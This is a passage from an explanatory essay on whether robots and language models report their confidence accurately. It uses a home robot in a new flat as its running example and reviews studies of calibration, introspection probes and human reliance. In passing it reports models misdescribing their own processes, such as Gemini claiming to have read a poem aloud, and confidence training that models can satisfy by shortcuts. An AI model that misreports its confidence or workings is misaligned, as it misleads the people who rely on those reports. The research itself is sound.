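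To check these records, two people annotated the same conversations while watching video from the searcher's head camera. The video could show, for example, that the searcher was in room 3 when a model had recorded room 2. A language model then compared the records and counted four kinds of discrepancy: contradictions between the two people's beliefs, false beliefs, missing updates, and beliefs that the video neither confirmed nor ruled out.

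Unsupported beliefs were a particular weakness of the language models. Over the six conversations, the counts were 446 for Gemma, 645 for o3-mini and 1,510 for Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 233 for people who had only the transcripts. But those people's records contained more contradictions than any model's, so not having the video caused them problems too.

The counts for the models and the humans can't be compared directly, because each model judged its own records and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the human ones. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz checked one conversation by hand and found that the judges were right about 73 to 88% of the discrepancies they reported in the models' records, but only 52% of those they reported in the human records. The sample of six conversations is also small.

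Their explanation for the models' mistakes still applies to the flat. The models inferred beliefs from patterns in language without reliable information about the space, and made mistakes when the conversation depended on where things were. If the woman says "it's in the one next to the fridge", a robot that has misplaced the fridge will also be wrong about where she thinks the cups are. It could then treat that mistake as an error in its model of her. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz recommend giving models structured maps or images, and having them express calibrated uncertainty instead of speculating.

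This dependence also affects the chance of success for a whole task. If the corrected figures were 70% for toast and 50% for the jam, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of getting both right would be 35%. Depending on how often the mistakes occur together, the chance could be anywhere from 20% to 50%, so the robot should also record how often it gets the whole breakfast right.

### What the robot can learn from her reactions

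A robot may keep acting on a preference after the evidence for it has weakened. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on conversations with simulated users whose preferences were established, uncertain or revised. In one example, a user says she prefers savoury food, later mentions exploring bakeries, and eventually says she has come to enjoy something sweet.

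People who compared possible replies wanted the assistant to act directly on an established preference 90% of the time, but on an uncertain one only 9% of the time. Otherwise they mostly wanted it to ask, check or offer options. The models took an acceptable approach in 83% of their replies when the preference was established, 37% when it was uncertain and 48% when it had changed. When the models only had to pick from four written replies, they chose an acceptable one at least 82% of the time on average in all three cases.

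The models could therefore recognise a suitable reply much more often than they produced one. Giving them a structured history of the user's preferences didn't consistently solve the problem. The risk for a robot in the flat is that it keeps making toast even though the move has made several of the woman's preferences uncertain.

The robot may do better if the woman tells it about a change. *CarryOn* (2026) describes a robot arm that remembered how a user liked sandwiches. After the user changed this preference in a separate conversation and then simply asked for a sandwich, the arm chose correctly in 20 of 24 steps. That is encouraging, but the woman may not tell the robot that she no longer likes toast.

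Dey and colleagues judged what models did, not whether their stated probabilities were right. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) comes closer to testing calibrated inference about a person. In its task, a model had to work out which piece its partner meant. Temperature scaling improved the calibration of the model's probabilities, but right and wrong choices still received almost the same scores. Asking the model separately how confident it was in each available piece distinguished right choices from wrong ones better. It may be worth having the robot record a separate estimate like this alongside the probability behind its choice.

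A record of how often the robot's predictions are right depends on the robot learning when one was wrong. This can be harder with predictions about a person than with predictions about a place. The robot can open a cupboard to check whether the jam is there, but if it makes toast for someone who wanted porridge, she may eat the toast and thank it without mentioning the porridge.

Politeness therefore biases the comparison by making the robot seem to know her better than it does. In the invented record, the robot was right 16 times out of 20 when it was 70% confident about her. If she mentioned only half its mistakes, the four it recorded were really eight, and it was right 60% of the time instead of 80%. Its accuracy would fall to 20%, the same as for the jam, if she mentioned only one mistake in four, so the ranking is fairly safe here. It would be much less safe if the robot had been right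 about the jam half the time.

The robot can reduce the bias by asking her occasionally, or by noticing that she has left the toast. But if she eats it, the robot may never find out that she would have preferred porridge.

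## Whether the sentence reflects the robot's internal state

On the first morning in the flat, "I don't know which cupboard the cups are in" is true whatever made the robot say it. One robot might say it after calculating that all eight cupboards are equally likely. Another might say it because its language model produces such sentences whenever someone mentions moving house. The woman can't tell the two apart that morning. A month later, the first has learned where the cups are and stopped saying it, but the second says it again when she tells a visitor about the move.

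### Template, language model or question

The simplest way to produce the sentence is to use a template. A program reads the cupboard probabilities and picks from sentences the designer has written, as Mavridis and Roy's robot arm did. The robot can also give the probabilities to a language model to put into words, or ask the language model how sure it is without giving it any measurements.

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes communicating uncertainty estimated by another method from asking a model to both estimate and communicate it. It surveys 53 publications on language models that express uncertainty and finds that most relied on prompting and used only numbers. In its tests of five commercial models, calibration errors reached 44%.

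Templates can fail too. With Mavridis and Roy's thresholds, the robot would use the same words at 0.71 as at 0.89. A designer can also attach a sentence to a variable that measures something other than what the sentence describes. A sentence attached to the drone's $\beta$, for example, would follow $\beta$ exactly but still mislead, because the robot would report doubt about the woman when she was only walking round boxes.

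### Changing one number

To find out whether a variable causes a sentence, a tester can change the variable, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the sentence changes in the right direction. Watching the robot at work isn't enough, because several things change together. On the first morning, the cupboard probabilities are even, but the camera image also shows boxes and the woman has just been talking about the move, so a language model could get the sentence right from the boxes alone.

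In the flat, the tester would save the robot's state at half past seven, then rerun that moment with the same image, request and conversation but different numbers.

| What the tester changes | What the robot should say |
|---|---|
| The cups go from equally likely in eight cupboards to 95% likely in one | It names the cupboard instead of saying it doesn't know |
| The probability of "milk, no sugar" falls from 0.9 to 0.5 | It is less sure about the tea and says the same thing about the cups |
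| The robot's records of accuracy for the woman and the flat swap places | It no longer says that it knows her habits better than the kitchen |
| The battery level falls from 80% to 60% | It says the same things about the tea and the cups |

Changes that should have no effect also matter. If the robot sounds less sure about the cups when only the tea figure has changed, its sentence reflects general doubt and won't help her decide what to check.

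A language model may word the same input differently each time, so the tester should run each version repeatedly. Suppose the robot says it doesn't know which cupboard is the right one in 19 of 20 runs when the probabilities are even, and in 17 of 20 when one cupboard has a 95% probability. The sentence then depends mostly on something other than the probabilities, probably the talk of moving.

A template easily passes the test if the change is large enough to cross a threshold. But passing doesn't show that the variable is calibrated, or that the sentence describes it correctly. For example, the template for $\beta$ would pass even though it wrongly attributes the effect of the boxes to the woman.

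Asking a language model how sure it is will fail if the cupboard probabilities are in a separate program, because changing them doesn't change the language model's input and so can't affect its answer. If one network handles vision, language and movement, the relevant state is a pattern of activity inside that network, and the tester has to alter that activity directly.

### Giving a language model the measurements

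Liu (2026), in *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture*, compared using a template and a language model to describe measured traits. Five simulated agents started out identical and developed different dispositions, such as calm or impulsive. Each had scores from 0 to 1 for cooperativeness, risk-taking and expressiveness. Liu first used the template, which always produces the same text from the same profile, to answer three interview questions for each agent. Liu then gave the questions and each agent's profile to a language model, DeepSeek-Chat. The prompt included the differences between the agent's scores and the group average, and an instruction not to invent traits or numbers that contradicted the profile.

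Liu measured the overlap between two interviews as the share of their combined vocabulary that appeared in both. With the verbaliser, the overlap was 0.57 for agents with different dispositions and 0.77 for control agents, which hadn't developed any. With DeepSeek-Chat, the averages over ten runs were 0.27 and 0.39. Both methods therefore produced more varied text when the profiles were more varied.

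That does not meet the causal test, because several parts of the profile changed at once. The prompt for DeepSeek-Chat also identified which agents were controls and included an instruction to match its tone to the agent's disposition. The word "impulsive" alone might have produced much of the difference. A stricter test would lower an agent's risk-taking score from 0.92 to 0.30 and keep the rest of its profile the same.

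In the transcripts, DeepSeek-Chat correctly reported that the impulsive agent was 0.55 above the group average on risk-taking. The agent's profile also gave the step at which its disposition had changed, but not the reason. DeepSeek-Chat wrote, "Whatever happened around then knocked me into this impulsive mode." For a pessimistic agent, it wrote that being expressive or cooperative "rarely seems to pay off" and that the agent didn't expect to change.

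Supplying the measurements ensured that the model got the numbers and the direction of the comparisons right, but it still added causes and forecasts. The instruction allowed these because they didn't contradict the profile. A robot that worked this way might say, "I don't know this kitchen yet because you've put things in unusual places, but I'll have it worked out by Friday." Its doubt about the kitchen would come from a measurement, but it would have invented the reason and the forecast.

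A designer could have the language model choose from a list of approved sentences, or have another program reject any claim that doesn't correspond to a variable. Either would give up some of the fluency that made a language model attractive.

Language models can at least respond to confidence figures supplied to them. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) describes an experiment close to the causal test. Researchers stopped four models partway through a problem, just after a mistake, and inserted confidence figures of 95%, 50% or 10% into otherwise identical text. The figures influenced how the models continued, although the confidence they wrote unaided rarely reflected their mistakes. This supports giving the robot's language model a measured figure. But the experiment only tested how the models continued a problem, so it doesn't show that they would describe the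 figure accurately to a listener.

Even if the model has the right number, it might use the wrong words for it. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled people's numerical interpretations of 115 phrases, averaging 336 ratings per phrase. They then had language models use such phrases while answering questions, and fitted values to the phrases to best predict which answers were right.

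People took "very likely" to mean about 85%, but the fitted value for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was 36%. For "almost certain" the figures were 92% and 68%, but for "sure" they were 83% and 84%.

Some of these values look unreliable. "Likely" was zero, and "very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume" all had exactly the same value, which suggests that the fit had little evidence about individual phrases. The values also reflect whether GPT-4o's answers were right, not what was happening inside the model when it chose the words, and the experiment didn't give GPT-4o a probability to describe. Still, the results are a reason for the robot to use a fixed table based on how people interpret such phrases, so that it says "very likely" only when its measured confidence is around 85%.

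### Asking a language model how sure it is

A robot's camera often gives it a poor view, and a language model's stated confidence may not reflect this. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports a test of Qwen2-VL, a small model that answers questions about pictures, under 19 image conditions. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. In one low-light condition, it averaged 0.87 even though only 22% of its answers were right. A confidence score taken from inside the model separated right answers from wrong ones well, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.99. If a robot used this model, a template based on the internal score would be much more informative than the model's own statement.

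A model's stated confidence may not respond to doubts it has just written down. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) compares confidence before and after a model hesitated in its written reasoning. Confidence moved by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases for Qwen3-VL and in 49% for another model, VL-Calibration. Neither model's confidence fell consistently after it hesitated.

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared eight language models' self-reports of wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity with measurements of those states from probes they built. A probe is a direction in the model's internal activity that separates, for example, responses written in a happy style from those written in a sad one. In 100 conversations per model, they read the probes after every response, asked the model to rate the same state from 0 to 9, and read the probes again as it began to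 answer.

Eight models and four states gave 32 model-state pairs. Before the question, the rating and the probe had a significant positive association in only 13 pairs, where the probe explained an average of 2% of the variation in the ratings. After the question, 19 pairs had such an association, and the probe explained 13.6%. Over a conversation, the ratings for wellbeing, interest and focus rose on average while the probe scores fell.

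Asking the question changed what Martorell and Bianchi were trying to measure. It moved the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and so did a question about the length of the previous response. If a robot's language model behaved the same way, the number it gave when asked "How sure are you about the kitchen?" could reflect its state after the question more than its state while it was looking for the cups.

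Martorell and Bianchi also ran a version of the causal test by pushing the model's internal activity along each probe's direction while keeping the conversation the same. The rating changed significantly in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 pairs, so it depended partly on the internal state. But the rating was more strongly associated with its own probe than with any of the other three in only nine pairs. A model's ratings of itself were also associated almost as strongly with its ratings of the user as with its ratings of "the assistant". A robot with these weaknesses could confuse its doubt about the kitchen with its doubt about the woman, or with the woman's own doubt.

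The probes measured something like mood, which is very different from knowledge of a kitchen. They may also have captured how the model was writing more than any lasting state. Martorell and Bianchi used one wording for each question. The largest model they tested had 27 billion parameters, and up to that size, larger models' ratings were no more specific to the matching probe than smaller models' ratings were.

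Evidence about confidence itself is more favourable. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) finds that the model appears to evaluate its answer just after finishing it, store the result, and retrieve it when asked for a number. Altering the model's activity at the last token of the answer changed the stated confidence, but altering it at the first token did not. The stored evaluation seems to concern how well the answer fits the question, not just the probability the model gave to its words.

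Stated confidence can come from an internal state other than the one the designer had in mind. Kumaran and colleagues found that activity inside Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, helped predict both its stated confidence and the confidence calculated from its answer probabilities. Each measure captured something the other missed.

### Summarising a spread of answers

A single number also leaves out the alternatives. If the robot is 60% sure of the left-hand cupboard, the woman would like to know whether the remaining 40% is on the drawer below or spread over the whole kitchen. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) develops a way to check whether a sentence conveys the full range of answers a language model might give.

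Let $A$ be a set of answers sampled from the model, $S$ a summary of its uncertainty, and $B$ a new answer from the same model. The ideal summary satisfies

$$p(B \mid A) = p(B \mid S)$$

so someone who has read only the summary can predict the next answer as well as someone who has read all the samples. To test this, Kirchhof and colleagues take 50 samples, hide a word in a new answer, and have a second model guess the word. It guesses once after seeing the samples and once after seeing the summary. The further apart its two sets of guesses are, the worse the summary.

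Suppose the robot's language model answers "the left-hand cupboard" 30 times, "the drawer" 15 times and "the worktop" five times. After reading "The cups are in the left-hand cupboard," the second model would put too much probability on the cupboard. Its guesses would be closer to those it made from the samples if it read "Probably the left-hand cupboard, but possibly the drawer" instead.

Good summaries scored higher than bad ones on the measure in 99.8% of cases. When the worse summary was accurate but left out some possibilities, the better one scored higher in 94.2% of cases, compared with 47.9% when a language model rated the summaries directly.

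Models did badly when they had to summarise their own uncertainty unaided. According to Apple's announcement of a later version of the work, *SelfReflect*, neither step-by-step reasoning nor additional training enabled them to do it. They succeeded when they first received a set of their own sampled answers, which in effect turned the task into putting supplied measurements into words.

The robot could do the same, but it would be describing how much its language model's answers vary. If a separate program holds the map and the cupboard probabilities, 50 answers from the language model may show only where people usually keep cups.

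### Whether "probably" keeps its meaning

A model could use hedging words consistently even if it used them differently from people. If it always said "perhaps" when it was 80% confident, a designer could translate the word into that number. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions.

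A model's confidence in a sentence was estimated as the fraction of its other answers to the same question that didn't contradict the sentence. If five out of 20 contradicted it, the confidence was 0.75. The value of a hedging phrase was the average confidence of the sentences that contained it.

These values were fairly accurate on new questions from the same set, with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On different sets, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. Each model's phrases also tended to have similar values, so the choice of phrase conveyed little.

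Most models' phrases stayed in roughly the same order from one set to another, partly because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase. Excluding this category lowered the average rank correlation from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, but hardly changed it for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

For most of these models, whether they hedged was more informative than how they hedged. If the same is true of the robot, the woman could learn something from its hedging about the cups, but very little from whether it said "probably" or "possibly". A phrase she had learned to interpret in the old house might also mean something different in the flat. These results show only whether words and confidence go together, since Liu and Cohan didn't alter the confidence to see whether the words changed.

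A designer could ignore the words and watch what the model does. In *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, a research report on the forum LessWrong, 11 models could either answer a question or pass it to a teammate. Most showed some ability to keep the questions they could answer, but the correlation between their choices and their earlier accuracy never exceeded 0.32. Some of that correlation may have come from visible clues such as the length of the question. A robot that relied on a language model like these to decide when to ask for help would often ask about the wrong things.

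### Training a model to state its confidence

Several methods published in 2025 and 2026 train language models to state their confidence more accurately, usually by rewarding confidence that matches the outcome. A simple reward is

$$1 - (c - y)^2$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it's wrong. If the model is right 70% of the time on some type of question, it earns an average of 0.79 by saying 70% and 0.75 by saying 90%. It therefore does best by being honest about its accuracy.

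But the reward depends only on the answer and the stated figure. A robot could earn it by learning that its guesses about new kitchens are usually wrong, without using its cupboard probabilities. It would do well on average but fail the causal test when those probabilities changed. Wang and colleagues' model, described earlier, learned a similar shortcut.

Training can change a model's internal processing as well as its wording. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) compares a model trained to state its confidence with the original. Stated confidence had shifted 86% more where the internal changes were most concentrated than where they were least concentrated. The researchers conclude that the model learned to draw on its reasoning when stating its confidence, but caution that this doesn't prove the stated figure is a calibrated probability of being right.

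In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) points out that most calibration training, including that of Li and colleagues (2025) and Damani and colleagues (2026), uses correctness as its target. He trained models to report their internal states instead. His questions included what the entropy, in bits, of the model's predictions was at a particular word, and which of its "experts" (specialised parts of the network) had ranked highest there. A program recorded the correct answers to these questions while the model was running, so the training rewarded an accurate report even if the model's original answer was wrong.

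The models learned to report many of these states, including entropy, but not how much of the routing weight the leading expert had received. When two experts were almost tied and tiny rounding differences decided the order, a model usually named one of the two but could only guess which ranked first. The model thus failed a demanding version of the causal test, in which the state changed while the visible text stayed the same.

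The entropy of a language model's next word is also a poor measure of the robot's uncertainty about the flat. It can be high because "cup" and "mug" are both likely words, even when the cupboard is not in doubt. Training the model to report this entropy would be a roundabout way to describe the cupboard probabilities, which could be inserted directly into a template.

### Whether the robot has to introspect

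In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) argue that a language model's report about itself is introspective only if it is accurate and caused by the internal state it describes. They asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe how it had done so. Gemini claimed to have "read the poem aloud several times", which it couldn't have done. They conclude that it was most likely imitating how people describe writing.

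Comșa and Shanahan treat another case differently. It involves temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. At a low temperature, Gemini examined the style of its recent answers and correctly estimated that its temperature was low. Given the same prompt at a high temperature, it wrongly denied having such a setting. They count correct estimates of this kind as minimal introspection, because the temperature had shaped the text from which Gemini inferred it, but they don't claim that any conscious experience was involved. By the same reasoning, a robot that opened four wrong cupboards and concluded from this that it didn't know the kitchen would be introspecting.

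One reply is that the woman only needs an accurate measurement of how often her robot is right about the cupboards, and a sentence that reports it. The robot doesn't have to introspect to provide these. Drivers rely on a fuel gauge because a float in the tank moves the needle, and she can rely on the sentence if the measurement determines what it says. It makes no difference to her search for the cups whether the part of the robot that produces the sentence is also the part that has the doubt.

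I think this reply is right about introspection, but being accurate on one occasion isn't enough to show that a sentence reflects the robot's internal state. A fuel gauge stuck at "empty" is accurate when the tank is empty. A robot that always says "I don't know this kitchen yet" during its first week in a new home will be right on the first morning, but wrong by the afternoon if someone has shown it every cupboard. What the robot knows about the kitchen has to cause what it says, so that the sentence changes when the robot learns more.

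## Whether stated confidence helps people decide

The woman may open the wrong cupboard even if the robot's confidence about the cupboards is well calibrated and its wording changes whenever that confidence does. She has to understand the sentence as the designer meant it, and when the robot is unsure, she needs something better than its guess to rely on. Many experiments have tested whether stated confidence helps people decide, using software that gives advice on a screen, such as a language model that answers medical questions.

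### Four measures of success

Hearing how confident an adviser is could change how much people trust it, how often they agree with it, how appropriately they rely on it, or how accurate their final decisions are. Trust is an attitude, which researchers often measure with a questionnaire. Agreement is how often someone's final answer matches the adviser's. Appropriate reliance means accepting the adviser's answer when it is right and rejecting or checking it when it is wrong.

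Suppose the robot guesses where 20 things are and is right about 12. If the woman accepts every guess, her agreement is 100% and she finds 12 things at the first attempt. If she accepts the 12 right guesses and rejects the eight wrong ones, her agreement falls to 60%, but her reliance is perfect. If she then looks for those eight in other wrong places, she still finds only 12 things at the first attempt. Her trust in the robot could rise or fall in either case.

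Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that people may trust a system highly without assessing its advice, or distrust it but have to rely on it anyway. They reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. The methods tested improved appropriate reliance in seven cases, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six. These counts cover much more than statements of confidence and don't include effect sizes, but they are a reason not to assume that telling people more will help them.

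### Why better-placed trust may not improve accuracy

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an early experiment in which 72 people predicted whether someone in American census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about the person, such as age and occupation, and made a prediction, which they could then keep or replace with an AI's. Half of them also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people.

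Participants who didn't see these scores switched to the AI about equally often whatever its confidence. Those who saw them switched much more often when the AI's confidence was above 80%, even when they had to hand over the decision without seeing its prediction. They relied on the AI more when it was more likely to be right, but their final predictions were no more accurate.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy suggest that this was because the people and the AI found the same cases difficult. The AI was right 75% of the time, while the participants were right 65% of the time on their own and were less accurate than the AI even where its confidence was lowest. A low confidence score correctly indicated that the AI might be wrong, but the participants' own answers were even more likely to be wrong.

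A little algebra shows what has to be true for confidence to help. Let $s$ be the share of cases in which the adviser's confidence is low. In those cases, the adviser is right with probability $a_{\text{low}}$ and the person, unaided, with probability $h_{\text{low}}$. In the other cases, the probabilities are $a_{\text{high}}$ and $h_{\text{high}}$. Compared with always following the adviser, following it only when its confidence is high changes the person's accuracy by

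$$s\,(h_{\text{low}} - a_{\text{low}})$$

Compared with always ignoring the adviser, it changes her accuracy by

$$(1-s)\,(a_{\text{high}} - h_{\text{high}})$$

An adviser's stated confidence is useful only if the adviser does better than the person when its confidence is high and worse when its confidence is low.

Suppose the robot is highly confident about ten of its 20 guesses and gets nine of those right. It is unsure about the other ten and gets three right. If the woman unpacked the boxes herself and remembers where 60% of the things are, she finds 12 at the first attempt whether she always follows the robot or always ignores it. If she follows it only when it is confident, she finds 15. If her son unpacked and her own guesses are right only 10% of the time, she finds ten this way, two fewer than if she always followed the robot. If the robot had been right about six things in each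 group, its confidence would have gained her nothing, even with her good memory.

### How people interpret the wording

A robot that speaks will usually express its confidence in words, and people may not learn from those words how confident the system has computed itself to be. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested this with 301 people and three older language models. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well, with AUROCs of about 0.75 to 0.78. When people read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right, their estimates had AUROCs of only 0.59 to 0.60.

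In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the explanation that followed. People were more confident in answers that began with surer wording, as they should be, but also in answers with longer explanations, even though the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A robot that gives several reasons for choosing the left-hand cupboard may therefore convince the woman more than one that just names it, even if both are equally likely to be right.

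The opening words in this experiment did not depend on the model's confidence. To estimate what would happen if they did, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match that confidence. In this subset, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. That is encouraging, but no participant used an assistant whose wording matched its confidence throughout.

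Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves after seeing the model's answer, and did no better than the models. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions. Like the people predicting incomes, they had nothing more accurate than the model to rely on.

Small changes in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports this rate for many phrases, including 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's", 92% for "I'm quite sure it's" and 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, so each may come from only about 25 responses. The differences between similar phrases could therefore be partly chance, but the drop to 4% is much too large for that.

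*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes earlier research in which hedging made people less confident in an AI's answers and less likely to accept them, without making their decisions more accurate. If the woman reacts in the same way, a robot that is 60% sure of the left-hand cupboard should not say "I'm not sure, maybe it's the left-hand one." She would probably disregard the guess, although it is far better than picking one of the eight cupboards at random.

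*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that, in a study by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when it said "I'm not sure, but...", and that the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. This suggests that a robot should say "I don't know which cupboard the cups are in" rather than "the location of the cups is uncertain".

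Explaining an AI's uncertainty sometimes has no measurable effect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people who received an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or neither. Their confidence in their own decisions averaged 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7, and they reported relying on the AI about equally. They were more confident when the AI's certainty was high, but the type of explanation made no difference. These are self-reports, so they don't rule out a change in what people chose.

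### Learning to correct an adviser's confidence

The woman will hear the robot every day, so she could learn that it exaggerates. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can do this. Each of the 200 participants completed 50 trials. In each trial, they watched coloured dots move for a second, then saw an AI's answer, with a confidence figure, about which colour had the most dots. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out whether they had judged correctly.

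The colours had equal numbers of dots and the AI was right half the time, so participants could not beat chance by watching the dots or by always accepting its answer. They could do better only by learning what the AI's confidence figures meant. Li and Steyvers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of confidence.

| The AI's confidence | Best rule | Participants correct, first 10 trials | Participants correct, last 10 trials |
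|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accept above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Accept above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Accept above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Accept below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People whose AI was overconfident or underconfident ended up doing as well as those whose AI had standard confidence. Reversed confidence, where a high figure meant that the AI was probably wrong, was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% failed to learn, meaning they were right no more than 60% of the time over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

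Li and Steyvers fitted a model of how people learned. If $c$ is the AI's stated confidence and $v$ is the person's own estimate of the chance that it is right, the model assumes that

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The number $b$ is the person's baseline trust, and $w$ is how much the AI's confidence affects her. If $w$ is negative, she takes high confidence as a bad sign. After each trial, she compares her estimate with the result $g$, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts both numbers:

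$$b_{\text{new}} = b + \alpha_b\,(g - v)$$

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \alpha_w\,(g - v)\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The learning rates $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$ set the size of the adjustments and can differ depending on whether the AI was right or wrong.

On average, participants started with baseline trust $b = 0.60$ and $w = 0.69$, so they took a stated 80% to mean about 83%. After a mistake by the overconfident AI, the learning rates were 0.46 for $b$ and 0.05 for $w$. If that AI says 80% and is wrong, $b$ falls to 0.22 but $w$ falls only to 0.63, and the person takes the next 80% to mean 75%. By the fiftieth trial, $b$ had fallen to −1.9 and $w$ had risen to nearly 3, so a typical participant took 50% to mean about 13%, but 80% to mean almost 90%.

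In the reversed condition, people who learned ended with an average $w$ of −2.15. Those who failed to learn ended with an average of 0.01, which means they had stopped using the AI's confidence but hadn't begun to read it backwards. After the AI made a mistake, people who learned adjusted $w$ about 30 times as fast as those who failed.

Reversed confidence appeared in one of Lee and Har's tests of robot models, where the worst uncertainty score tended to be higher for successes than for failures. Someone living with such a robot might learn to ignore its confidence but would be less likely to learn to use it.

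The results for overconfidence are more encouraging for the woman in the flat. If the robot says it is 80% confident in its guesses but is right less than half the time, she can find this out by opening cupboards. But the experiment made learning unusually easy. The AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the language models that Steyvers and colleagues tested. Feedback was immediate, and most people finished all 50 trials in about nine minutes.

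In the flat, the robot might take a week to make 50 guesses, and it would be learning the kitchen in that time, so her correction could soon be out of date. She might also need separate corrections for its guesses about her and about the flat, whereas Li and Steyvers gave each participant only one pattern to learn.

Their participants also had only the AI's confidence and its past results as evidence. The woman can look at the cupboard, which is a better way to avoid a mistake, but being able to check may make her think less about what the robot's numbers mean.

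### How much detail to give

A robot could give one confidence figure for breakfast as a whole, or one for each step. Villavicencio and colleagues tested a similar choice with 192 people, who answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of a language model. Everyone got the same answers from the model, four right and four wrong, and could check them by opening links or searching the web.

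One group saw no uncertainty information. Another saw a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a score. The fourth saw individual words shaded red, with darker shading where the model had given a word a lower probability.

The shaded words increased agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose for both right and wrong answers, so the shading made people more likely to accept an answer but not noticeably better at judging whether it was right. This is possibly because most words in a fluent answer have a high probability, so they were left unshaded and looked reliable. The diagram and the single score had no clear effect on agreement.

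The diagram made people check less. With no uncertainty information, people opened links for 55.7% of questions and searched the web for 34.2%. With the diagram, those figures were 31.8% and 24.7%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. However, people who saw it were also more selective, and searched about twice as often when the model was wrong as when it was right.

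None of the three displays reliably improved accuracy. People were right 65.7% of the time without any uncertainty information, and between 61.7% and 64.8% of the time with it. The scores may have been too optimistic, because Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used the kind of uncalibrated estimates that current systems produce. The questions were also so hard that people could check an answer and still get it wrong. One participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got half the questions wrong.

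The experiment also can't isolate the effect of detail, because the displays differed in both their design and their method of estimating uncertainty. The shading might have worked differently with better scores. Even so, the diagram is the closest match to a robot that reports separately on each part of its knowledge. If its effect carries over, the woman may feel that she doesn't need to look at the worktop because the robot has carefully described what it knows about it.

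### Evidence and things to check

People may use an adviser's reasons better than its confidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with 16 AI systems. On some questions, the players agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AIs, each with a confidence score and an explanation, before choosing a final answer.

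Here the people and the AIs had different strengths, partly because the question writers aimed for that. The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. At least one of the two AIs was right 77.6% of the time, so the teams did slightly better than they would have by picking a correct AI answer whenever there was one.

The confidence scores contributed little to teams' decisions. Someone watched recordings of the matches and noted the reasons teams gave for each decision. Teams cited confidence in only 2.2% of decisions, and 52.3% of those decisions were right. In one example, an AI was 93% confident that the element midway between boron and fluorine was carbon, while another was 87% confident that it was nitrogen, the right answer. These scores weren't directly comparable because they came from different systems. The same is true of uncalibrated scores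 from the robot's person model and surroundings model.

Players gave up wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation pointed to particular clues in the question. Gor and colleagues examined 57 features of explanations, and only citing evidence predicted both whether the AI was right and whether players chose its answer. Players otherwise favoured superficial features such as quotations, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI was right.

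They observed these patterns without varying the explanations experimentally, so the systems that cited evidence may have been better or had easier questions. Explanations also don't always help. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy showed nine people how much each fact about a person had contributed to the AI's prediction of that person's income, and this didn't change when they followed the AI. Nine people is a very small group, but the result is a reason to specify what kind of explanation a robot should give. The woman can check "I saw you put a cup in the left-hand cupboard last night" against her own memory, but she can't do that with "I'm 85% sure."

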